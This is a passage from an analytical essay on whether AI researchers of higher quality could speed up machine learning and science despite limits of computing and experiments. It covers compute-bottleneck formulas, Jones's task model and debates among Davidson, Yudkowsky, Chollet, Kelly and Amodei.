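Each trial in a game also takes very little time and compute. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero learned from about 29 million games in 40 days. The AI company in the opening case, with a budget for 100 experiments a year, would need 290,000 years to run that many. Each game also ended in a clear win or loss, whereas an experiment can fail because of a bad idea, a coding mistake or a test that was too small.

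Competition exaggerates differences in skill. If one researcher would take 10 years to make a discovery and a rival would take 9.5, the rival would win the race and perhaps get all the credit, but everyone else would get the discovery only half a year earlier. Similarly, odds of 46 to 1 in favor of Stockfish over Carlsen do not mean that Stockfish produces 46 times as much of anything. Self-play also gives a program an opponent at its own level, which becomes harder to beat as the program improves. Researchers have no equivalent supply of problems that are always just difficult enough to learn from.

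Some research can be made more like a game, in which an AI system can practise many times against an exact standard. For example, a computer can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, or time a new version of a program in seconds. Results from games are a better guide to such research than to fields that depend on slow or expensive tests. Much of machine learning research lies in between. Its experiments run in code and produce numerical results, but a trial of a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

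## Could a smarter researcher do machine learning with fewer experiments?

Machine learning researchers usually test an idea by training a network with it. If a far better researcher needed as many training runs per discovery as the best human does, a company with a fixed stock of computers would gain little from employing it. To produce a large gain, the researcher would have to learn more from the same amount of computing.

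### Ways to save computing

In the earlier example, 5 of one researcher's 100 experiments were useful, compared with 20 of 100 for a better researcher. Predicting which experiments will be useful is the most direct way to run fewer of them, but there are at least four other ways.

A researcher can test ideas on smaller networks. If testing an idea on a network that costs a hundredth as much to train leads to the same conclusion, the same budget covers 100 times as many tests. Avoiding bugs also helps, though the gain is limited. If coding mistakes ruin one run in five, eliminating them yields 25% more useful runs.

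Stopping failed runs early can save more. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs fail, and that a researcher can recognise and stop each failure a quarter of the way through. The 100 runs then use about a third of the computing they would otherwise need. Even a researcher who recognised every failure at once could reduce computing only by a factor of ten this way, because the ten successful runs still have to finish.

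A researcher can also use each run to test several changes at once. With seven changes to a training method, for example, the researcher can combine them in a suitable pattern across eight runs and use all eight results to estimate the effect of each change. Testing one change at a time would take about 32 runs to reach the same precision. The eight-run design assumes that the changes don't alter one another's effects, but in machine learning they often do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that a set of improvements together cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.9, although their separate effects implied a factor of 21.7.

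Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much these kinds of savings would speed up research, first with AI systems that match the best human coders and then with systems that match the best human researchers.

| Source of speed-up | With AI coders | Further gain with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving computers quickly to the most promising project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
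| Fewer bugs, early stopping and less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste through quality | not included | 1.5 to 5 |

Much of this comes from labour that is cheap and fast enough to check every experiment beforehand and watch it as it runs. Only the last row is specifically about researcher quality, and it covers quality only up to the human maximum.

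Multiplying the rows together probably overstates the total, because the savings overlap. A researcher can't save computing by stopping a run early if better judgement has already prevented that run. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined having 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the separate speed-ups multiplied to about 14, but when asked directly how much faster overall progress would be, they said about 5 times.

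### How much does a good guess save?

How much a good guess helps depends on what a researcher would have learned from each test without it. Suppose only one of 1,024 possible designs works, and the researcher has to find it.

In some searches, each test can rule out half of the remaining candidates. If one of 1,024 changes to a program has broken it, a programmer can undo 512 of them, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat with the half that contains the fault. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten tests are enough. In other searches, each test covers one design and a failure reveals nothing about the rest, so finding the one that works among 1,024 takes about 512 tests on average.

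Now suppose that a better researcher can narrow the field to 16 designs by thought alone.

| Kind of test | From 1,024 designs | From 16 designs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| One by one | about 512 | about 8 | about 60-fold |

In both rows, the same insight removes 63 of every 64 candidates. Halving tests would have removed those candidates in only six experiments, so good judgement saves the most experiments when each one reveals the least. Inventing a halving test also takes ability. A researcher who found one for a problem that others searched one candidate at a time would cut the work from 512 tests to 10, without any better idea of where the answer lay.

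Machine learning includes both kinds of search. The best training step size usually lies between values that are too large and too small, so every result helps to locate it. A new network design may fail because the idea is bad or because one setting was wrong, so researchers learn much less from a single failure.

A shortlist also has to be reliable, so a researcher who makes bold guesses must know how far to trust them. If the shortlist of 16 designs omits the right one 10% of the time, the researcher will sometimes test all 16 and then have to search the other 1,008. The average number of one-by-one tests rises from about 8 to about 60, and the reduction in testing falls from 60-fold to less than 9-fold.

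### Do small tests predict large ones?

Small experiments save computing only if their results hold in large networks. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training language models with up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial models have. They measured how much less computing newer methods needed to match the performance of older ones.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, at small scale, all the improvements they tested together made training less than ten times as efficient. An earlier estimate, based on hundreds of published models, was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team attributes most of the difference to improvements whose value grows with scale.

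The most important change was the replacement of the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 350.

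A researcher who compared the two designs only at the smallest size would have seen a useful improvement but badly underestimated it. An invention could also perform worse than existing methods in small tests and better in large ones, so even the most able researcher might reject it after a small test. Confirming its value would take a large run.

Yet Gundlach and colleagues found the widening gap between the designs using small networks. A good researcher can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, but extrapolation magnifies errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small test, and that this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. With a million times as much computing, the new method would be 128 times as efficient. A researcher who measured the growth per tenfold increase as 1.7 instead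 of 2 would predict 48 times, and one who measured it as 2.4 would predict 382 times.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments to find how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more training data. They recommended too little data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, in the paper that introduced their Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved computing efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The mistake arose partly because the original experiments were small, but later researchers also found that Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of its count and had used the same warm-up period for every run. A better researcher might have caught both errors without a larger experiment.

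There is also evidence of rapid progress at a fixed and fairly small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains in their small models, but their study stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on better training data, and their largest network had about a fiftieth as many parameters as GPT-2.

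Random variation also limits how few experiments a researcher can run. Two runs of the same method give slightly different results because each starts from different random numbers. If a method's scores on some test have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, detecting a 1-point improvement four times out of five takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a half-point improvement takes about 63. A better researcher can reduce the noise, for example by giving both methods the same data in the same order, but can't predict the random part of a result by reasoning.

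### Taste also comes from experiments

People develop research taste largely by seeing which ideas work, so a researcher who needs fewer experiments today may have needed many in the past. An AI system can learn from other people's experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI systems to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or to pick the most promising recent discoveries using only older information. A company's records could supply thousands of these exercises without any new large runs.

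However, the records cover only past methods at past scales. A company that trains three models of the largest size in a year gets only three results at that size, and a new method can make some of the older lessons obsolete. A smarter researcher might learn as much from three results as others learn from thirty, but would still have no results at a scale that nobody had tried.

### What could a superintelligence learn from a falling apple?

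Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) uses an extreme case to argue that a mind can learn a lot from little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second. Over a month and a half, they encode about four million binary digits, which form a picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years, and by the third picture, scientists have worked out much of that universe's physics.

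Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists use their observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He accepts a limit, because no one can expect one binary digit to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. The same limit applies in the halving test, where ten answers identify one design among 1,024. Four million digits could in principle distinguish 2 to the power of four million possibilities, so the limit is far beyond anything human scientists achieve.

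titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, objects that real observations contain much less useful information than their size suggests. After 2,000 frames of a video of a falling apple, another frame adds almost nothing. The video also lacks the evidence that would support the right theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and the faintest breeze would move them more. A viewer would have better reason to think that objects accelerate downwards than that masses attract each other. To measure this attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build apparatus that shut out wind and vibration. General relativity is even harder to detect, because its predictions differ from Newton's only in effects such as the slight bending of starlight near the sun.

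Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That is plausible, because Bernhard Riemann had devised the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it. But titotal is right that choosing between theories requires observations for which they make different predictions. Greater ability probably reduces the number of experiments needed to think of a good idea more than the number needed to confirm it.

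The story is also poor evidence about researcher quality alone, because a whole civilisation spends ten years studying each picture. The senders are so slow that humans have half a billion years to think during three of the senders' days.

Unlike in the apple example, a machine learning researcher has the complete program and all the data, so the result of a training run is already determined, apart from the random choices. The researcher lacks only the computing to work it out. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson mentions the extreme case of an unlimited number of AI workers who do a network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experiments. In practice, this would use far more computing than running the experiment. Thinking saves computing only when it finds a shortcut, such as a theory that predicts the result with less computing than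 the run.

### The compute-bottleneck formula

People who doubt that such shortcuts will go far often borrow a formula that economists use for factories. Applied to research, it is

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is experiment throughput, C is the computing available for experiments and L is research labour, all relative to today, so X = 1 when C = L = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters compared with labour, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is negative, either can be a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits throughput however much the other grows.

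If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without end, and X approaches a limit of α^(1/ρ) × C. The table shows throughput when C stays at 1 and α is 0.5.

| Labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 13 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 43 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 87 | no limit |

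With ρ at −1, unlimited labour only doubles throughput. The AI Futures model uses a central estimate of −0.155, which caps the gain at about 87-fold. Even a thousandfold increase in labour raises throughput only 13-fold, so diminishing returns to labour matter long before the cap. The cap is also very sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.66 lowers it from 87 to about 15, the figure Lifland recalled for unlimited coding labour in the model.

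Sceptics of rapid AI progress have taken ρ from studies of other industries. The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a cap of about 6. Davidson replies that economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many factors of ten. Those cases also involve more workers rather than smarter ones. He thinks a cap below 10 is implausible and that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

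One commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the cap depends on where the calculation starts. If we start with a company that has today's computers but only one slow researcher, set its computing and labour to 1, and use the same α and ρ, the formula implies that no number of brilliant colleagues could make it more than about six times as fast. Real companies with the same computers are already far more than six times as fast as that company would be. The formula could still be right, but α would have to reflect how short of computing companies already are.

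### Estimates from companies and researchers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour replaces computing, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two were probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). With a fixed amount of computing, the gains from more labour are capped if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

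When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, they estimated it at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper.

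Neither result is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They also treated all labour as equal in quality, so the estimates can't show what a better researcher would achieve with the same computers.

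Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. Davidson argues that they don't, because algorithms did not improve more slowly even though the world could run fewer such experiments than ten years earlier. The number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient. Algorithms have improved 700-fold since GPT-2, so a company can train many more models of GPT-2's ability on the same computers. This helps only if experiments at that level still answer the questions that matter for larger models.

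Researchers have been asked in informal polls how much computing limits their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a Twitter poll with 185 responses, in which the median respondent expected their research to go 1.2 to 2 times as fast with ten times as much computing. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times as fast. With a tenth of their computing, the six expected to work at a median of 60% of their current speed, with answers from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for researchers at leading companies, because safety research often needs less computing than work on the largest models.

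With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.155, the formula predicts that cutting computing to a tenth would reduce throughput to 29%, lower than either figure. One way to match the 40% is to reduce α to about 0.36, but this raises the cap on output from 87 to more than 700. Lifland's figure of 15 for unlimited coding labour would require an α of about 0.66. Even if the researchers answered accurately, their answers about modest changes in computing are therefore very weak evidence of what happens with nearly unlimited labour.

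In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Later work has not solved this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat this computing power as a possible bottleneck and ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on experiments compared with staff and other inputs.

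All the caps assume that computing power stays fixed, and they would rise tenfold if it grew tenfold. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 without superhuman research taste. Very fast progress would therefore not prove that returns to researcher quality are high.

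### Is quality a kind of labour?

The formula has no separate term for researcher quality, and the dispute is largely about where to put it. If a researcher who is ten times as good counts as ten researchers, L rises to 10. Throughput then rises to 1.8 times its original level with ρ at −1, or 2.9 times with ρ at −0.155. A researcher a hundred times as good would raise it to just under 2 times in the first case and 6.7 times in the second. The limits, however good the researcher, are 2 times and 87 times.

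The AI Futures model instead multiplies throughput by research taste, so ten times the taste makes the same experiments ten times as valuable, whatever ρ is. In some of the AI Futures (2025) simulations, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate.

Quality could also enter the formula through C. Once abundant labour has pushed throughput to its cap, X is proportional to C, so a researcher who halves the computing needed for each experiment doubles throughput. Whitfill and Wu include a number for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the size of the largest, instead of a hundredth, the same computers can run ten times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's conclusions assume that this number stays fixed, so that AI systems extrapolate no better than humans, but an AI researcher above the human maximum might well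 do better.

A better researcher would probably do all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one does the work of ten ordinary researchers, needs half as much computing per experiment, and chooses experiments three times as valuable. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.155, research goes about 13 times as fast. With ρ at −1, it still goes 10 times as fast, even though ten times the labour alone would not have doubled the speed. A severe shortage of computing therefore does not rule out high returns to researcher quality.

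But the other two factors have limits too. Researchers can reduce the computing used per experiment only until small tests stop predicting the results of large ones. Once most experiments succeed, a better success rate alone can't keep raising the value of each experiment. The AI Futures taste scale extends the human curve far upward, to an eventual limit, but no one has measured how many fewer experiments a researcher beyond the human maximum would need.

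## Is intelligence what holds science back?

Most sciences depend on the physical world far more than machine learning does. An experiment may need a telescope, a colony of mice or a thousand patients, along with funding and permission. Sceptics argue that waiting for these things is the main limit on progress, so a far more capable researcher would have to wait too.

The argument is strongest where scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas for every one it can test. A researcher far above the human maximum would think of more, but those would have to wait for testing too. Better selection would help only if the researcher could tell which ideas were best before testing them. Some tests also take a fixed time. A cancer trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, no matter who designs it.

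### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Someone has to run more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly (2017) also thinks there is no evidence that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems, though he allows that this might turn out to be true.

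Kelly is right that thought alone can't replace missing data, but an AI researcher could order experiments, as human scientists do. How much a better researcher would achieve depends on how many experiments it needs and how long they take, which Kelly does not estimate. He also says that imaginative or persistent scientists often succeed where the cleverest fail. This is a reason not to measure researchers by IQ alone, but it doesn't show that researcher quality matters less, since quality includes imagination and persistence if they lead to better research.

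His point about time applies more to a faster researcher than to a better one. In an invented example, a project takes four rounds of experiments, each with one year of thinking and two years of laboratory work.

| Researcher | Rounds | Years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Thinks instantly | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Chooses better experiments | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Does both | 2 | 4 | 3 |

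Faster thinking alone can't shorten the project to less than eight years. Choosing better experiments can, because it reduces the number of rounds needed. If only one round is needed, the project takes three years, or two if the thinking is instant.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. If one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In an AI Podcast interview titled *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but gives science as an example of how the other parts then hold it back. This argument differs from his 2026 claim that intelligence itself has an upper bound.

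Part of Chollet's evidence is that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power in proportion. He also thinks that science advances at a steady pace despite growing resources. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, although the number of scientists was growing about tenfold every fifty years. How much physics advanced is a matter of opinion, and the comparison is about having more scientists, not better ones. Chollet's explanation in 2012 was that discoveries get harder to make, not that scientists lacked instruments or data.

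Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. He objects that human brains all have much the same design, so the small differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. This weakens Chollet's inference but gives no estimate of what such a mind would achieve.

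Chollet's boldest claim was that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but still had to wait for their computers, progress might still be 50 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a 30-fold speed-up makes progress 7 times as fast. This fits Yudkowsky's figure well, since a 1,000-fold speed-up would make progress about 52 times as fast if the same power law continued. Both figures are guesses, however, and concern speed rather than quality.

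In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky adds that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. People who list limits today might likewise miss ways around them. The example also partly supports Chollet, because people learned how gases behave through experiments, which even a brilliant thinker in 1517 would have needed.

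### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much greater intelligence helps with each task, and over what period. He borrowed from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and research may similarly gain little from more intelligence when something else is scarce.

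Amodei lists five limiting factors, including the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He also lists human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, and physical laws, such as the limit set by the speed of light.

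The remaining factor is intrinsic complexity, which includes chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a researcher who measures the starting conditions 1,000 times as accurately can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A millionfold improvement adds about twenty days.

Amodei expects more intelligent researchers to find ways around some of these limits over time. They might replace an animal experiment with a test on cells, build a larger particle accelerator, or persuade a government to improve its clinical trial system. Returns could then be low in the first year and much higher over ten years.

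For biology, he predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human scientists would achieve in 50 to 100. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A few people make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

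Repeated success is weaker evidence for returns to quality than it first appears, because it may also reflect the resources that an early success brings. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold acceleration doesn't show how much one better researcher would add, because it also assumes greater speed and numbers. He imagines millions of AI systems, each more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

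He doubts that even these systems could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some must follow others. But he is open to the idea that they could make 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both views make sense if each round of experiments takes a fixed amount of time but many projects can run at once.

### A missing idea and a missing machine

Amodei's main example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. He says scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

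But a lack of data also held back CRISPR. In 1987, biologists found a strange pattern of repeated DNA, but they didn't know it was part of an immune system. In 2005, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They needed large collections of viral DNA sequences to see this, and those didn't exist in the 1980s. A far better researcher might have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not all of them.

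A clearer case is from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Some medical papers had reported that people with the syndrome had unusually thick blood, and others that fish oil made blood thinner, but Swanson found none that connected the two. Although all the information was already in libraries, confirming the idea still took a trial. A small one published in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients.

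By contrast, physicists predicted the particle called the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't find it until 2012. Their theory did not specify its mass, and no accelerator before the Large Hadron Collider, built in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva, could produce enough of the particles to confirm that they existed. Better physicists in 1964 could not have confirmed the prediction by reasoning alone, though they might have designed a suitable accelerator sooner.

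### The simple limit

A short calculation gives the most that AI could add if it did only part of the work. Let s be the share of a research group's effort that goes to tasks AI can take over. Suppose that AI then does those tasks instantly and for nothing, and that the group moves all the freed effort to the rest. The remaining tasks used to get a share 1 − s of the effort and now get all of it. If every discovery needs as much of these tasks as before, output rises by a factor of

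1 / (1 − s)

If AI takes over half the work, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If 90% of a program's running time disappears, the program runs ten times as fast, and further improvements to that 90% can't make it any faster.

The calculation assumes that people can switch tasks. If a company's AI does all the data analysis but the analysts can't run laboratory experiments, output may not rise at all.

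### Jones's formula

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) relaxes the assumption that discoveries need every task in fixed proportions. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. A negative number, θ (theta), measures the third factor and works like ρ in the compute-bottleneck formula. The more negative θ is, the more the scarcest task limits progress.

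Suppose a laboratory spends a share s of its budget on tasks at which AI then becomes infinitely productive. Jones's limit on the increase in progress, slightly rearranged, is

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 − 1/θ)

| Share of budget, s | θ → −∞ | θ = −1 | θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

As θ falls towards minus infinity, the exponent approaches 1 and the formula becomes the simple limit. When θ is −1, the exponent is 2, so 90% gives a hundredfold instead of a tenfold increase.

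The extra gain comes from moving budget between tasks. Suppose two tasks each get half of the budget and each have an output of 1. When θ is −1, overall output is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/1 + 1/1), which is 1. If AI makes the first task's output infinite, overall output rises to 2 with no other change. Moving the saved half of the budget to the second task doubles that task's output and raises overall output to 4.

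For a given strength of bottleneck, the limit in the compute-bottleneck formula was lower because the company could not spend its savings on more computing. Some physical limits work the same way. If the remaining task is waiting for mice to grow old, more money won't make them age faster, so at θ = −1 a share of 90% gives ten times the output rather than a hundred times.

Jones favours a θ of about −1. He cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in each of hundreds of fields of science and technology. θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But the study compared teams with different members, so it shows how people's contributions combine, not how machines' do.

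He also points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. This is good evidence that θ is below zero, but not that it is as low as −1. If such calculations once used a tenth of the budget, even a θ of −0.1 would limit the gain to about threefold.

### How good, and at how much?

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. Jones gives an example in which θ is −1, machines already do half of all research tasks, and those tasks use a third of the budget. The table applies his formula to machines of different productivity, with today's rate of progress set to 1.

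| Machines' productivity compared with today | AI takes over 25% of human tasks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 100 times | 3.4 | 6.8 | 59 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 8.2 | 133 |
| Infinite | 4 | 9 | 225 |

The return to a better AI system depends heavily on how much of the work it does. Raising productivity from 10 to 100 times today's level speeds up progress by about a third if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, but more than fourfold if it takes over 90%. Jones finds that with a θ of −1, progress can't become ten times as fast until AI, however good, takes over about half of human researchers' work.

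Even 225 is too high for a field that depends on instruments, because in this example every machine becomes infinitely productive, including microscopes and particle accelerators. Suppose instead that half of the money spent on machines goes to equipment that AI can't improve or replace. That equipment uses a sixth of the original budget and the remaining human tasks use a fifteenth, so the limit falls to about 18.

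Jones measures progress per dollar, so his model does not account separately for waiting time. A laboratory with enough money can run a hundred mouse experiments at once, unless each depends on the result of the one before.

### Where is genius worth most?

A very able researcher may also help more with some questions than with others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model a manager who divides questions between plentiful routine workers and a few geniuses. Routine workers extend existing knowledge, while geniuses can work out a new answer to any question.

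In the model, every question lies at some distance d from the nearest thing people already know. A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, which falls to zero at distance q. Beyond that distance, the worker does better not to answer. A genius always finds the right answer, but doing so takes more effort at greater distances, so the net value is 1 − ηd², where η (eta) measures how quickly the effort rises. The table uses invented values of q = 0.25 and η = 2.

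| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Advantage of genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A scarce genius therefore adds most at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers can no longer help. The genius adds less on closer questions because other people can do nearly as well, and less on more remote ones because each answer takes more effort, even though only the genius can answer them.

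A researcher far above the human maximum would change this pattern. Suppose it could work out new answers with a tenth of the effort, so that η fell from 2 to 0.2. At a distance of 0.25, the value of its answer would rise from 0.875 to 0.99, a gain of 13%. At 0.5, the value would rise from 0.5 to 0.95, nearly double. Such a researcher should therefore work on more remote questions than a human genius should attempt.

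Agrawal and colleagues conclude that if companies can use AI geniuses that are less efficient than human ones, the human geniuses should at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

The model assumes, however, that a genius can answer any question through mental effort. That assumption suits a mathematical problem better than the search for the Higgs boson. The model also caps the value of any answer at 1, so it can't represent a discovery that opens a new field.

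### Mathematics, machine learning and drug development

Whether thinking is the scarce input depends on the field. Jones expects a superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. The table compares mathematics, machine learning and drug development. Its budget shares for thinking are invented, and its limits assume that AI does all the thinking for free and changes nothing else.

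| Field | Main physical need | Usual wait for a result | Share spent on thinking | Limit, fixed proportions | Limit, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none | None, apart from checking | 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Machine learning | Computing | Minutes to months | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Drug development | Cells, animals and patients | Days to years | 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 |

A mathematician can finish a proof without leaving a desk. Other people may take months to check it, though a computer can check a formal proof much faster. Outside limits therefore hardly restrict returns to researcher quality in mathematics, which depend mainly on whether better ideas exist and how hard they are to find.

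Machine learning researchers depend on computing power, but they can copy, pause and repeat their experiments exactly, and can often learn from small ones. In drug development, a test on cells may not predict what happens in animals, and animals are an imperfect guide to people. Drug researchers also need permission at each stage and patients who agree to take part.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) find in *AI in Science* that the returns to AI tools differ among the natural sciences and between stages of research. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where few observations conflict with accepted theories. Tools that help with design, such as the protein program AlphaFold, offer clearer gains than tools that suggest questions.

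### Better experiments, simulation and new instruments

The limits in the table assume that each discovery needs the same amount of physical work as before. A better researcher could reduce that amount by choosing better experiments. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If a researcher could raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, each approved drug would need half as many trials. A perfect researcher could reduce them tenfold, far more than the 1.25 or 1.6 in the table. No researcher could be perfect, though, because some side effects appear only when people take the drug.

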